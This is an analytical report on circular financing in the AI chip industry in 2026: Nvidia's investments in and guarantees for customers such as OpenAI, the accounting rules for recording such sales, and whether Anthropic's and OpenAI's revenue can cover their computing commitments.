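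Nvidia's guarantees and rental commitments are more concentrated than its sales. Of the $150 billion that Kress reported for October, 70 percent backs OpenAI. Smith wrote before Nvidia signed any of the Ohio guarantees, which weaken his case for diversification. If AI does well but OpenAI loses to its competitors, Nvidia could keep its sales by supplying the winners and still have to pay OpenAI's rent. Foroohar's image of a tower fits this risk better than it fits Nvidia as a whole, because Nvidia could afford the payments.

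Officials worry more than Smith does about the ties between companies. In a speech on 16 November, Michael Barr, a Fed governor, listed circular financing among the possible threats to financial stability (Roach, *Meet Your Overlords*, 2026). The International Monetary Fund warned in October that $1.4 trillion of circular AI deals could deepen a market correction (Stan, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, 2026). That total is probably too high if it counts announcements at face value. Smith concedes that the deals leave the industry more vulnerable to a general AI crash.

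AI chip financing most resembles telecom where customers need new investment to pay existing bills. Winstar failed when it was refused $90 million. Nvidia is guaranteeing OpenAI's leases because the landlord's lenders would not rely on OpenAI alone. Hyperscalers can pay Nvidia for chips out of advertising or software sales, and Anthropic now has large revenue of its own. Smaller labs and the neoclouds that serve them are much more like Winstar, and a few months without new investment could stop their payments and their orders at the same time.

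AI does worse on the test of how long the assets last. Fibre stays usable for decades, so cables that nobody needed in 2001 were used later, though mostly under new owners who had bought them cheaply. The switches and radios that suppliers had financed did not last as well, and chips may last no better. If rents for a given chip fall 22 percent a year, as July's contract prices implied, a chip that stands idle for three years will earn less than half its original rent when demand returns. An investor in AI chips who is right about demand but three years early can therefore lose most of the money. Nvidia's largest promise is less exposed to this risk than the chip leases are, because the Ohio site should outlast several generations of chips, and another tenant could install new ones if OpenAI leaves.

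## Do these deals inflate reported revenue?

Critics who say that circular deals inflate revenue can mean one of three things. They may mean that the sales are fictitious, because the chips never arrive or the customer never has to pay. They may mean that the sales are real but would not have happened without the seller's money. Or they may mean that several companies report revenue from the same demand, so their combined revenue overstates how much customers spend on AI. Only fictitious sales are fraud, but a company whose sales are all real can still lose much of its revenue if it stops helping its customers pay.

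### What would count as evidence

The telecom boom provides a precedent for fictitious sales. In 2001, Qwest swapped network capacity with other carriers, including Global Crossing, and reported its side of the swaps as revenue, although each side ended up with roughly what it had started with. To show that a chipmaker was also reporting fictitious sales, a critic would need evidence such as chips that never left the warehouse or a secret promise to take them back. Lucent's fraud case rested partly on undisclosed promises to customers.

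No evidence of this kind has come out about Nvidia. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $177.8 billion, while customers' unpaid bills rose by $24.6 billion, so it collected about $153 billion. It also spent $42.4 billion on other companies' shares in those six months. Even if all of that had come back as payments for chips, customers would still have paid Nvidia more than $110 billion from other sources. More than half of the revenue came from hyperscalers, whose own accounts record these purchases as capital expenditure.

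*With Jensen Huang back as CEO* (Estrada, 2026) cites press reports that the SEC is investigating Nvidia's accounting. The exact focus is unclear. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, according to *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (Hürriyet Daily News). Estrada mentions two matters that have attracted attention. The first is how Nvidia recorded sales in Singapore, which affects where revenue is reported more than the total. The second is that Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, reportedly asked colleagues in the spring how the company chose the borrowers it supported and how it valued its guarantees.

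Sales that depend on the seller's money are harder to identify, because nobody can see what the customer would have done without it. Jato's orders clearly depended on Lucent's credit, but OpenAI could have paid for many of the same chips with the $92 billion that other investors put in alongside Nvidia's $30 billion. Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Estrada that Nvidia's support makes it harder to assess the underlying demand for its chips, which can be true even if every sale is genuine.

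Adding up revenue across the AI supply chain counts some of the same money more than once. Suppose businesses pay an AI lab $10 billion to use its models. The lab pays a hyperscaler $7 billion for computing, the hyperscaler rents part of that capacity from a neocloud for $4 billion, and the neocloud buys $3 billion of chips. The four sellers report a total of $24 billion in revenue, although the final customers spent only $10 billion. Each company's figure is correct, and the same overlap occurs when sales of wheat, flour and bread are added together. The overlap misleads only people who add the figures together or treat each company's growth as separate evidence of demand.

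Nvidia has disclosed that some of its sales depend on spending by its customers' customers. It said its sales to AI clouds and other businesses grew partly because hyperscalers rent from those clouds. It also estimated that one "AI research and deployment company", a description OpenAI uses of itself, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. If OpenAI cut its spending, revenue could therefore fall at a hyperscaler, a neocloud and Nvidia.

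### What the accounting rules require

US accounting rules are fairly good at preventing fictitious sales, but they do much less about sales that depend on the seller's money.

If a supplier pays a customer, it must subtract the payment from its revenue unless it gets something separate in return, such as shares or computing time. A chipmaker that sells servers for $100 million and hands $10 million back to the customer reports $90 million in revenue. If it does get something in return, it subtracts only the amount it overpays. Paying $10 billion for shares worth $7 billion would reduce its revenue by $3 billion. The same rule applies to Nvidia's contract with Lambda, under which Nvidia pays about $3.71 an hour for each of 10,000 units over four years. If the fair price were $3, Nvidia would have to subtract about $250 million from its revenue and could treat only the rest as a research cost.

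To apply this rule, accountants need to know the fair price. For a private lab's shares, the best evidence is what other investors pay at the same time. Others invested $92 billion in OpenAI alongside Nvidia, so Nvidia probably did not overpay much for its shares, unless those investors also had something to sell to OpenAI. The rule also covers payments to a customer's own customers, but only if they buy the supplier's product from it. A lab that rents computing from a cloud company is buying a service rather than chips, so the rule may not cover money that Nvidia gives the lab.

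A seller also cannot record revenue unless it will probably collect substantially all of what the customer owes. Otherwise, it has to treat any cash it receives as a liability, generally until it has nothing left to deliver and no duty to return the money. The seller makes this judgment at the start. If the customer looked able to pay then but fails a year later, the seller records a bad debt but does not reverse the revenue it already recorded. The seller can meet this requirement by funding the customer itself, since a lab that has just received $1 billion from a chipmaker can pay the chipmaker's bill for $1 billion.

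Warrants that a supplier gives to a customer, as AMD did with OpenAI, count as a discount. The supplier estimates their value on the day it grants them and subtracts that amount from its revenue as it sells the chips. It normally doesn't change the estimate if its share price rises later. Suppose AMD's warrants were worth $12 billion when it granted them. If their value eventually reached the full $96 billion, AMD would still have subtracted only $12 billion from its revenue, although its other shareholders would have given up eight times as much.

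Suppliers sometimes receive warrants as well. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia received warrants in listed companies that were worth $824 million at the end of the quarter. It deferred most of the benefit instead of recording it immediately as income.

Gains on a supplier's stakes in other companies do not count as revenue. Nvidia reports them as other income, below operating profit. In the six months to July they came to $23.7 billion, or 17 percent of its pre-tax profit of $141.4 billion. An investor who judges the chip business by Nvidia's net profit will therefore overrate it. This effect is easier to see than any effect on revenue.

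A large enough stake in a customer can reduce a supplier's reported revenue, because a supplier that controls a customer must combine their accounts and exclude sales between them. Nvidia owns about 3.5 percent of OpenAI and owned about 5 percent of CoreWeave in 2025, far too little for this to apply. The answer is less clear for the "infrastructure financiers" in which Nvidia had invested $3.3 billion by July. Some of these are variable interest entities, but Nvidia concluded that it did not have to consolidate them. If that conclusion were wrong, Nvidia would have to exclude any chip sales to them from its revenue.

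A supplier that guarantees a customer's debt as part of a sale generally has to treat some of the price as a fee for the guarantee and record that part later, as the risk passes. Nvidia accounts for its guarantees of AI clouds' leases as derivatives and judged their fair value insignificant. Even if Kress had good reason to question the valuation, a correction would not have changed revenue much. If the guarantees were worth 10 percent of the $3.5 billion that Nvidia had guaranteed for AI clouds in July, their value would be $350 million, or 0.2 percent of Nvidia's half-year revenue.

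### A $10 billion example

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, paying a fair price for the shares. The lab spends the $10 billion on chips that cost $2.5 billion to make, which is about Nvidia's ratio of production costs to sales. The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back, so it has spent a net $2.5 billion and owns a stake in the lab. The table shows the outcome in billions of dollars.

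| Final value of the stake | Revenue | Profit on the chips | Gain or loss on the stake | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 7.5 | +10 | +17.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 0 | +7.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.5 | −5 | +2.5 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 7.5 | −7.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | −10 | −2.5 |

The chipmaker reports revenue of $10 billion and a profit of $7.5 billion on the chips whatever happens to the lab. But it has in effect swapped chips for shares, so it gains only if its stake in the lab turns out to be worth more than the $2.5 billion the chips cost to make. The revenue shows that it delivered $10 billion of chips at list price, but not that anyone was willing to give up $10 billion for them.

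If chips are scarce, the stake has to be worth more to justify the deal. Suppose another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash. The chipmaker could then have made a $7.5 billion profit without taking any risk on the lab, so the stake has to be worth at least $10 billion. The investment also adds nothing to revenue in that case, because the chipmaker would have sold the chips anyway. The investment inflates revenue most when the chipmaker has spare chips.

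Suppose the lab borrows the $10 billion from outside lenders instead, and the chipmaker guarantees the loan. The chipmaker receives $10 billion from the lab and spends $2.5 billion on production, so it has $7.5 billion more cash. If the lab repays the loan, the chipmaker keeps the $7.5 billion. If the lab defaults before repaying anything and the lenders recover $5 billion from its assets, the chipmaker pays the other $5 billion and is still $2.5 billion ahead. It breaks even if the lenders recover $2.5 billion, and loses $2.5 billion if they recover nothing.

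With a guarantee, the chipmaker faces the same losses as with the investment but gives up the chance of a large gain. Its revenue is also nearly the same. If it estimates a 10 percent chance of default and expects the lenders to lose 60 percent in a default, the guarantee is worth about $600 million. The chipmaker records $9.4 billion of revenue when it delivers the chips and the remaining $600 million as income over the life of the loan.

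A $10 billion investment appears in the chipmaker's cash-flow statement as money going out, but a guarantee appears only if the chipmaker has to pay, so the sales it supports seem to be funded entirely by others. Anyone measuring how much revenue depends on a supplier's support therefore has to count cash investments and guarantees separately.

### What the BIS measured

In their BIS bulletin of October 2026, Frost and colleagues measured how common these ties are among 1,246 AI firms, ranging from chipmakers to companies that sell AI applications. They took investment deals from the database PitchBook and trading relationships from the data company FactSet, then searched by hand for any that were missing. They found 972 investment relationships between pairs of AI firms from 2021 to 2025. They called a relationship circular if one firm also supplied the other at any time in those five years.

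By their measure, AI firms supplied 55.2 percent of the investment in AI firms. Deals in which an investor also traded with the company it invested in made up 46.4 percent of this money but only 16.1 percent of the number of AI-to-AI deals, so they were about four and a half times as large as the others on average. The investor was the supplier in 64 percent of these deals, as Nvidia is to many AI clouds. Multiplying 55.2 percent by 46.4 percent suggests that deals with a trading partner made up about a quarter of all investment in AI firms.

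Frost and colleagues could not see how much each investor contributed to a deal, so they counted the full value of every funding round that included at least one AI firm. Their estimate therefore does not mean that a quarter of anyone's revenue is circular. Suppose a lab bought $20 million of servers from a chipmaker and two years later raised $5 billion, with $100 million from that chipmaker and the rest from pension funds. The whole $5 billion would count as circular, although the chipmaker's money could pay for at most $100 million of chips and the only known sale came before the investment. Because the 55.2 percent figure also counts whole rounds, it overstates how much of the money came from AI firms.

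The definition also includes customers that invest in their suppliers, perhaps to secure scarce parts. Such an investment may help the supplier expand, but it does not fund purchases from the supplier. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is broader than the one usually used in the press, which requires the financing deal itself to include a purchase.

The figures also leave out the value of some deals, which PitchBook does not know, and guarantees like the one for OpenAI's site in Ohio, which are not investments. So the bulletin gives neither an estimate of inflated revenue nor an upper limit on it. It does show that the largest investments in AI firms often involve a company that trades with the recipient, which is a good reason to look at individual suppliers' accounts.

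### How much of Nvidia's revenue could its own money explain?

Nvidia does not disclose how much of the money it invests in customers is spent on its products. But its accounts show how much it has spent on shares in other companies, and the sales paid for directly with this money cannot exceed that amount. The table compares that spending with revenue for the same period. For the first two years, the spending figure is net additions to stakes in private companies, taken from the note on *Non-marketable Equity Securities* in Nvidia's annual accounts, so it excludes listed companies such as Intel.

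| Period | Spent on shares ($bn) | Revenue ($bn) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | 1.3 | 130.5 | 1% |
| Year to January 2026 | 17.4 | 215.9 | 8% |
| Six months to July 2026 | 42.4 | 177.8 | 24% |
| Three months to October 2026 | 15.7 | 115.8 | 14% |

The $58.1 billion that Osmonbekov reported equals 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue for the nine months to October 2026. Nvidia's cash could therefore have paid for at most about a fifth of its sales in that period, not counting money it had invested earlier.

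The true share is probably much lower. Some of Nvidia's money goes to companies that are not important customers. Its listed holdings include Intel as well as SpaceX, which does buy many Nvidia chips, according to Dina's *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (2026). Labs also spend part of what they raise on salaries, and part of the rent they pay to cloud providers covers electricity, buildings and the providers' profits. Much of the cash Nvidia invested in 2026 was probably still unspent in October.

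However, Nvidia's cash could support more sales than it could pay for directly. In the earlier example of the $1 billion cluster, the customer pays rent of $350 million a year. If Nvidia invested $350 million in an AI lab, the lab could pay the first year's rent, and its rental contract might persuade lenders and a neocloud to spend $1 billion on Nvidia's equipment straight away. Nvidia would then report nearly three times as much revenue as it had invested. Most of that money would come from the lenders and the neocloud, but they might not have spent it without Nvidia's investment. They would also be relying on the lab to find the other four years' rent elsewhere.

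Guarantees and promises to rent capacity need a separate estimate. As of July, Nvidia had agreed to rent up to $36 billion of capacity from AI clouds, typically over six years. A $1 billion cluster with running costs of $70 million a year must bring in $1.42 billion over six years to cover its costs before interest. If the promised rent has to cover these costs, $36 billion supports at most about $25 billion of equipment.

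Nvidia had also guaranteed about $13 billion of leases and other obligations by October, apart from the Ohio site. If all of that were for buildings, and chips and other equipment cost three times as much as the buildings, the guarantees could support another $39 billion of equipment. That would bring the total to $64 billion, or 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue for the nine months.

That estimate is generous because it assumes that Nvidia made all the equipment and had already delivered it. The first large payments under the rental agreements fall due after January 2027, so some of the clouds had probably not yet installed their chips. Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, and its potential obligations take effect gradually as builders complete each project, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Some of the clouds would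 also have found other support. But the estimate depends heavily on the rule of thumb for buildings and equipment, which may not fit these leases.

The 20 and 22 percent estimates can overlap, because a neocloud can use Nvidia's investment, rental promise and lease guarantee to buy the same chips, so it would be wrong to add them to get a circular share of 42 percent. Sales to hyperscalers provide a check on both estimates. Hyperscalers accounted for about 52 percent of Nvidia's revenue over the nine months to October, and Nvidia expects them to keep securing their own sites and power. Nvidia's direct support mostly helps its other data-centre customers, which bought about $120 billion of equipment, or 41 percent of total revenue. But its investments in labs can also lead to sales to hyperscalers, which rent computing to those labs.

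The largest guarantee has not yet supported any reported revenue, because the leases for the Ohio site start in Nvidia's 2029 financial year at the earliest. Anthropic's first lease deal cost roughly $35 billion per gigawatt of chips. At that price, the Ohio site's 4.25 gigawatts would bring Nvidia about $149 billion. If the nine phases opened a year apart, Nvidia's revenue from the site would be about $17 billion a year, or 4 percent of its current annual rate of revenue. If they all opened within three years, it would be about $50 billion a year, or 11 percent.

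In that case, the valuation of the guarantees would matter more. Nvidia disclosed that it gave them in exchange for near-exclusive use of the site, so its auditors may have to decide whether part of the guarantees' value should be treated as a discount on the chips. If the guarantees were worth $10 billion, treating the whole amount as a discount would reduce revenue from the site by about 7 percent.

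### Nvidia's reply to its critics

In November 2025, Nvidia sent Wall Street analysts a memo answering Michael Burry and other critics point by point, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Issues Memo Rebutting Skeptical Analyst* (2025). Burry had accused several AI companies of "suspicious revenue recognition" because of investments in their customers. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against Enron before it collapsed, had also criticised Nvidia's financing of its customers.

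Nvidia replied that, unlike Lucent, it did not rely on vendor financing to increase revenue, and that its customers paid within 53 days, according to *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*. According to American Bazaar, Nvidia also argued that its investments were a small fraction of its revenue and that AI start-ups raised most of their money from outside investors.

The memo's point about investments was accurate at the time but went out of date almost immediately. In the nine months to October 2025, Nvidia spent about $5 billion on other companies' shares, or roughly 3 percent of its $147.8 billion revenue. It added $17.4 billion to its private stakes over the full financial year, so at least $12 billion of that must have come in the three months to January 2026, equal to about 18 percent of its $68.1 billion revenue for that period. Nvidia had agreed to invest up to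 $10 billion in Anthropic in the same month as the memo, so it knew that its past spending was a poor guide to its future spending.

Customers now take about 60 days to pay on average, up from 53. At July's rate of sales, the extra week adds about $7 billion to unpaid bills. Nvidia attributed the increase to longer payment terms for certain investment-grade customers, which are the least likely to default. The bigger problem with the 53-day figure is that prompt payment is weak evidence of where the money came from. In the $10 billion example, the lab can pay for its chips on the day they arrive with either the chipmaker's investment or a loan that the chipmaker has guaranteed.

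Nvidia's denial that it relied on vendor financing has become harder to defend. In its quarterly report of August 2026, it warned that AI clouds and labs could not always get the finance they needed and that this might slow its revenue growth. It described its guarantees as one way it was addressing the problem. It had also promised to rent capacity from AI clouds, and it expected those clouds to install "incremental" Nvidia equipment, meaning equipment they would not otherwise have bought. Nvidia now supports some customers in order to sell more chips, which is the purpose of vendor financing, though "rely" may still be too strong a word since many of its customers need no help.

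The claim about outside investors has held up better. Investors other than Nvidia supplied three quarters of the money in OpenAI's $122 billion round. The 55.2 percent figure in the BIS bulletin is consistent with this because it includes outside investors' money in the same rounds. But the memo's argument covers only Nvidia, and some of the other investors may also be suppliers.

Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025) reported that Burry stood by his analysis after the memo. He wrote that he was not comparing Nvidia to Enron: "It is clearly Cisco." The comparison to Cisco is a different accusation from suspicious revenue recognition, and a more plausible one. Enron faked much of its profit, whereas Cisco sold most of the equipment it reported selling in 2000. Cisco's sales fell the next year because many customers had built networks that earned too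 little to pay for more equipment.

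## Is there enough paying demand to service the debt?

A chip loan lasts about five years, and a supplier's investment in an AI lab might cover the first year's rent. After that, the rent has to come from customers who pay to use the lab's models, or from new investors who expect such customers to appear later. Customer demand matters most for leases and neocloud loans that depend on rent from an AI lab, above all Anthropic or OpenAI, and much less for hyperscalers' bonds.

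### Who pays the labs?

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its filings give the clearest view of a lab's customers. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent came from businesses that pay by usage. These businesses use the models for programming, accounting and other office work. Individual subscriptions make up much of the rest.

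By 30 September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had each brought in at least $10 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A company with many customers can still depend heavily on a few. In 2025, two unnamed customers each supplied 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese report citing Reuters. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two programming assistants. Both also offer other labs' models, so they could move their users to those models.

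Cursor's maker is a start-up, and a lab's sales to start-ups can overstate final demand. Suppose a start-up collects $10 million from its own users, raises $20 million from investors and pays a lab $25 million. The lab reports $25 million of revenue, but at least $15 million of that came from investors, who may not invest again next year. Anthropic does not appear to publish how much of its revenue comes from companies that rely on investors' money in this way. The share has probably fallen, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown twelvefold in a year and few start-ups could increase their fundraising that fast.

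Existing customers account for most of this growth. Anthropic put its net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning that the same group of customers now spends about nine times what it spent a year earlier. If that figure is comparable with the twelvefold rise in revenue, customers from a year ago provide roughly three quarters of today's sales. This is good evidence that businesses that tried the models wanted more. But in June the research firm PitchBook (2026) treated it as an open question whether the retention figure would hold up if recalculated under standard accounting rules. These customers have also not yet been through a year in which they had to cut costs.

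### What Anthropic earns and what it owes

The table shows Anthropic's revenue and operating results in billions of dollars. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | – | −1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | 144% | +1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | 47% | −0.6 |

Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation matching programme. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) explains that most of this came from the rising value of the company's convertible notes. That part of the loss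 is an accounting loss and does not use up cash.

In early November, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. It raised the figure to $900.9 billion on 10 November and gave a payment schedule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The table is based on the assumption that the total to the end of 2030 includes the first year's payments.

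| Period | Commitments ($bn) | Average per year ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

About half of the total therefore falls due by the end of 2030, at an average of $106 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October. The company calculates this run rate by scaling up 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions, so the figure is neither recorded revenue nor a forecast. The average annual payment is 31 percent higher than the run rate, and Anthropic also has to pay salaries and other costs.

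How fast revenue must grow depends on how much of it Anthropic can spend on these commitments. In the first half of 2026 it spent about $12.1 billion on computing, or 74 percent of its revenue. Kahn also reports that the company says it makes more than $2 for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. The half-year figures give only $1.35, so the company must be using a narrower measure of cost or a different period. The next table assumes revenue starts at $81 billion a year and grows at a steady rate until the end of 2030.

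| Share of revenue spent on the commitments | Growth needed per year | Revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% | $128bn |
| 74% | 28% | $204bn |
| 50% | 49% | $364bn |

Even 49 percent a year is only about what Anthropic achieved in the third quarter alone. But growth could slow too quickly. The quarterly rate fell by about two thirds between the second and third quarters. If it kept falling by two thirds every quarter, revenue would level off at around $84 billion a year, too little to cover the average payment. Two quarters are a poor basis for a forecast, and October's run rate was already slightly above that path, but the calculation shows how much the payments depend on future growth. The table also assumes that the computing already ordered is enough to serve the extra customers.

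Anthropic has plenty of cash in the meantime. It had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, including an undrawn credit line, according to Nolan. It then sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, or $93.5 billion before fees, though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). Parekh reported that chipmakers and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same time. Together these come to about $266 billion. If revenue exactly covered Anthropic's other costs, that would pay for the commitments until about the middle of 2029.

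A default in the next two years therefore looks unlikely. But rent payments made on time during that period will not prove that revenue from customers is covering the rent, and more than a fifth of the money from the share sales came from companies in the chip supply chain.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company had to arrange computing capacity years before it knew how much revenue that capacity would bring. Buying too little would send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave the company unable to pay. He said it planned around a low-growth case that he expected to beat about nine times out of ten, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The rule is sensible, but outsiders cannot check the forecast behind it, and Anthropic has since signed some very large contracts.

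### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published much less. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, according to PitchBook, and may go public in 2027. Until it publishes a prospectus, the available figures come from its executives and leaks to the press. The figures below are older than Anthropic's.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company's annualised revenue would pass $20 billion by year-end. He put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it was targeting roughly $600 billion of computing spending by 2030. The new target is lower even allowing for the shorter period, which suggests that some of the $1.4 trillion was never firm.

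According to the same report, OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, used up about $8 billion of cash and expected more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030. That would require growth of about 85 percent a year for five years. Spread evenly over those years, the $600 billion would come to $120 billion a year, nine times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Anthropic's average yearly payment is 23 times its 2025 revenue, so it would have looked even worse a year ago. A high ratio at the start therefore does not show that a lab will fail, but it does mean that investors have to pay most of the bills until revenue catches up.

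OpenAI has relied more on consumers than Anthropic has. Millions of small subscriptions are unlikely to disappear all at once, whereas a business customer can move a $10 million account in a single decision. But consumers can also choose free or cheaper models, and most chatbot users do not pay.

### How much of the clouds' backlog rests on two labs

A supplier's backlog is contracted revenue that it has not yet earned. Much of the suppliers' backlog comes from a few AI labs, although investors often treat a large backlog as evidence of demand. The table uses the suppliers' disclosures and announcements from the winter of 2025–26 and press reports of Oracle's contract with OpenAI.

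| Supplier | Date | Backlog | OpenAI's part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2025 | $625bn | About $281bn | 45% |
| Oracle | November 2025 | $523bn | About $300bn | 57% |
| CoreWeave | September 2025 | $55.6bn | Up to $22.4bn | 40% |

Anthropic's $30 billion commitment to Azure made up about another 5 percent of Microsoft's backlog, so two labs accounted for roughly half of it. These shares have probably changed since then. CoreWeave, for example, has signed large contracts with Meta.

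Anthropic has since become a very large customer of several other clouds. By late October 2026, it had committed at least $475 billion to cloud computing, according to Kahn, including at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. The commitment to Google's cloud alone was about $121.3 billion by early November, Rijo reported. The remaining $85 billion or so of Kahn's total is with other providers, including the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda. A neocloud that had borrowed to serve Anthropic might not survive losing its business, though a hyperscaler could.

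Anthropic could not cancel 80 percent of the $518 billion of commitments that Reuters had reported by early October, according to 程. Some of its agreements have minimum purchases or take-or-pay terms. But its contract with SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, allows either side to cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The remaining payments from October 2026 total about $40 billion, but Anthropic could leave after paying less than $4 billion, so a lender should count only the smaller sum as security.

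Disclosure is uneven too. Cape Fear Advisors traced a deal between Anthropic and CoreWeave, reported at $6.8 billion, to a press release but did not find it in any of CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator.

Even when a lab cannot cancel its contract, payment depends on the lab's ability to pay. If the lab goes bankrupt, the cloud has a claim for unpaid rent and must look for another tenant. Finding one would be fairly easy if customers had moved to a rival lab that needed more computing, but much harder if customers were using less AI in general, because every lab would then have spare capacity. A backlog split between OpenAI and Anthropic therefore protects a cloud against the failure of one lab, but does little to protect it against a general fall in demand.

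### Why demand may be sufficient

Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence that demand is large enough. Thousands of businesses chose to increase their spending, and most could have cut it at short notice. Their spending is therefore better evidence of demand than a lab's five-year contract with a cloud provider, which the lab may be paying for with investors' money and cannot easily leave. The labs also do not need to grow nearly as fast as they have recently to pay what they owe.

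Capacity has been scarce as well. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, even though it costs significantly more than computing under long contracts. At that pace, short-term computing would cost $20 billion a year. Anthropic plans to replace these purchases with long-term capacity as it comes online, so not all of the $70.7 billion due in the first year is additional spending.

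A third argument is that Anthropic could redirect some of its computing if money became short. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion, about 15 percent of its revenue, on computing to serve customers, and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models. It could use some of that development capacity to serve customers, or rent it to others where its contracts allow. But a lab that stopped developing new models might soon lose its customers to labs that continued.

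Hyperscalers can pay the interest on much of the wider debt from their other businesses, without any AI revenue. At 6 percent, interest on the $1.1 trillion of public debt that the Fed counted would be $66 billion a year. Analysts expected five large technology companies to have $577 billion of operating cash flow in 2025. The comparison is rough because those five companies do not owe all of the debt, and they will also have to repay or refinance the principal on their share.

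### Why it may fall short

The labs' spending commitments run longer than their contracts with customers. Kahn reports that Anthropic's customers had contracted to pay it about $10.8 billion as of June 2026. That is about 15 percent of what Anthropic owes in the year starting in October, and just over 1 percent of its total commitments. Other customers will certainly spend money too, but they have not promised to. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

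Competition is also lowering prices. Nolan reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47 percent. The effect was modest but could become much larger. If the average price halves every year, customers have to use twice as much to keep revenue level, and about 2.6 times as much for revenue to grow 28 percent. The extra use requires more computing, unless the labs find ways to serve it more efficiently.

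In September 2025, the consultancy Bain & Company estimated that paying for the computing the world would need by 2030 would take $2 trillion of revenue a year, and that the industry would fall about $800 billion short. Anthropic's $81 billion is 4 percent of the $2 trillion. But the estimate covers data centres that nobody had yet built or financed, and companies can build fewer of them if revenue disappoints. The shortfall therefore casts more doubt on the largest construction plans than on the repayment of existing loans.

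PitchBook calculated in June that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 40 to 50 percent. Revenue would have to grow 47 to 58 percent a year from October's run rate to reach that range. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar rights, so the new shareholders probably need even better results. Lenders need much less, since they get their money back as long as Anthropic pays its rent, even if its shareholders do very badly.

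In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman described the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large". If AI does not help businesses produce more or spend less, they will eventually stop increasing their AI budgets. Some may be spending now because their competitors are, or to find out whether the models are useful.

Furman's reading does not conflict with the labs' revenue so far. Anthropic's run rate is only about a quarter of a percent of US output, and some of its customers are abroad. Even if customers gained twice what they paid, the effect would be hard to find in national statistics. But $2 trillion of revenue would be about 6 percent of US output, or nearly 2 percent of the world's, and customers could not pay that much for long without gains large enough for economists to see. Weak productivity figures in 2026 are therefore little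 help in judging whether Anthropic can pay its rent in 2027, but similar figures in 2029 would be a serious warning.

### The assumptions in dispute

Optimists and pessimists mostly accept the same revenue figures. They disagree about how fast growth will slow, whether usage will grow faster than prices fall, and how much computing capacity the labs could give up without losing customers.

The growth data support the optimists for now. Anthropic's run rate rose about 25 percent in roughly a quarter, from about $65 billion in August, by Parekh's figures, to $81 billion at the end of October. That is slower than the third quarter's 47 percent but many times faster than the commitments require. Usage has so far grown much faster than prices have fallen. Chip rents fell in November as new supply arrived, so start-ups' attempts to offload computing are a worse sign for demand.

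There is much less evidence on the third point, because no leading lab has yet had to make deep cuts. Anthropic spends about four times as much on computing for development as on computing for customers. If competitors keep releasing better models, it may need most of that development spending to stay in business. PitchBook estimated in June that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44 percent, which would leave less money to spare than the 15 percent figure suggests. The two figures may differ because the 15 percent covers only computing, not the other costs of serving customers.

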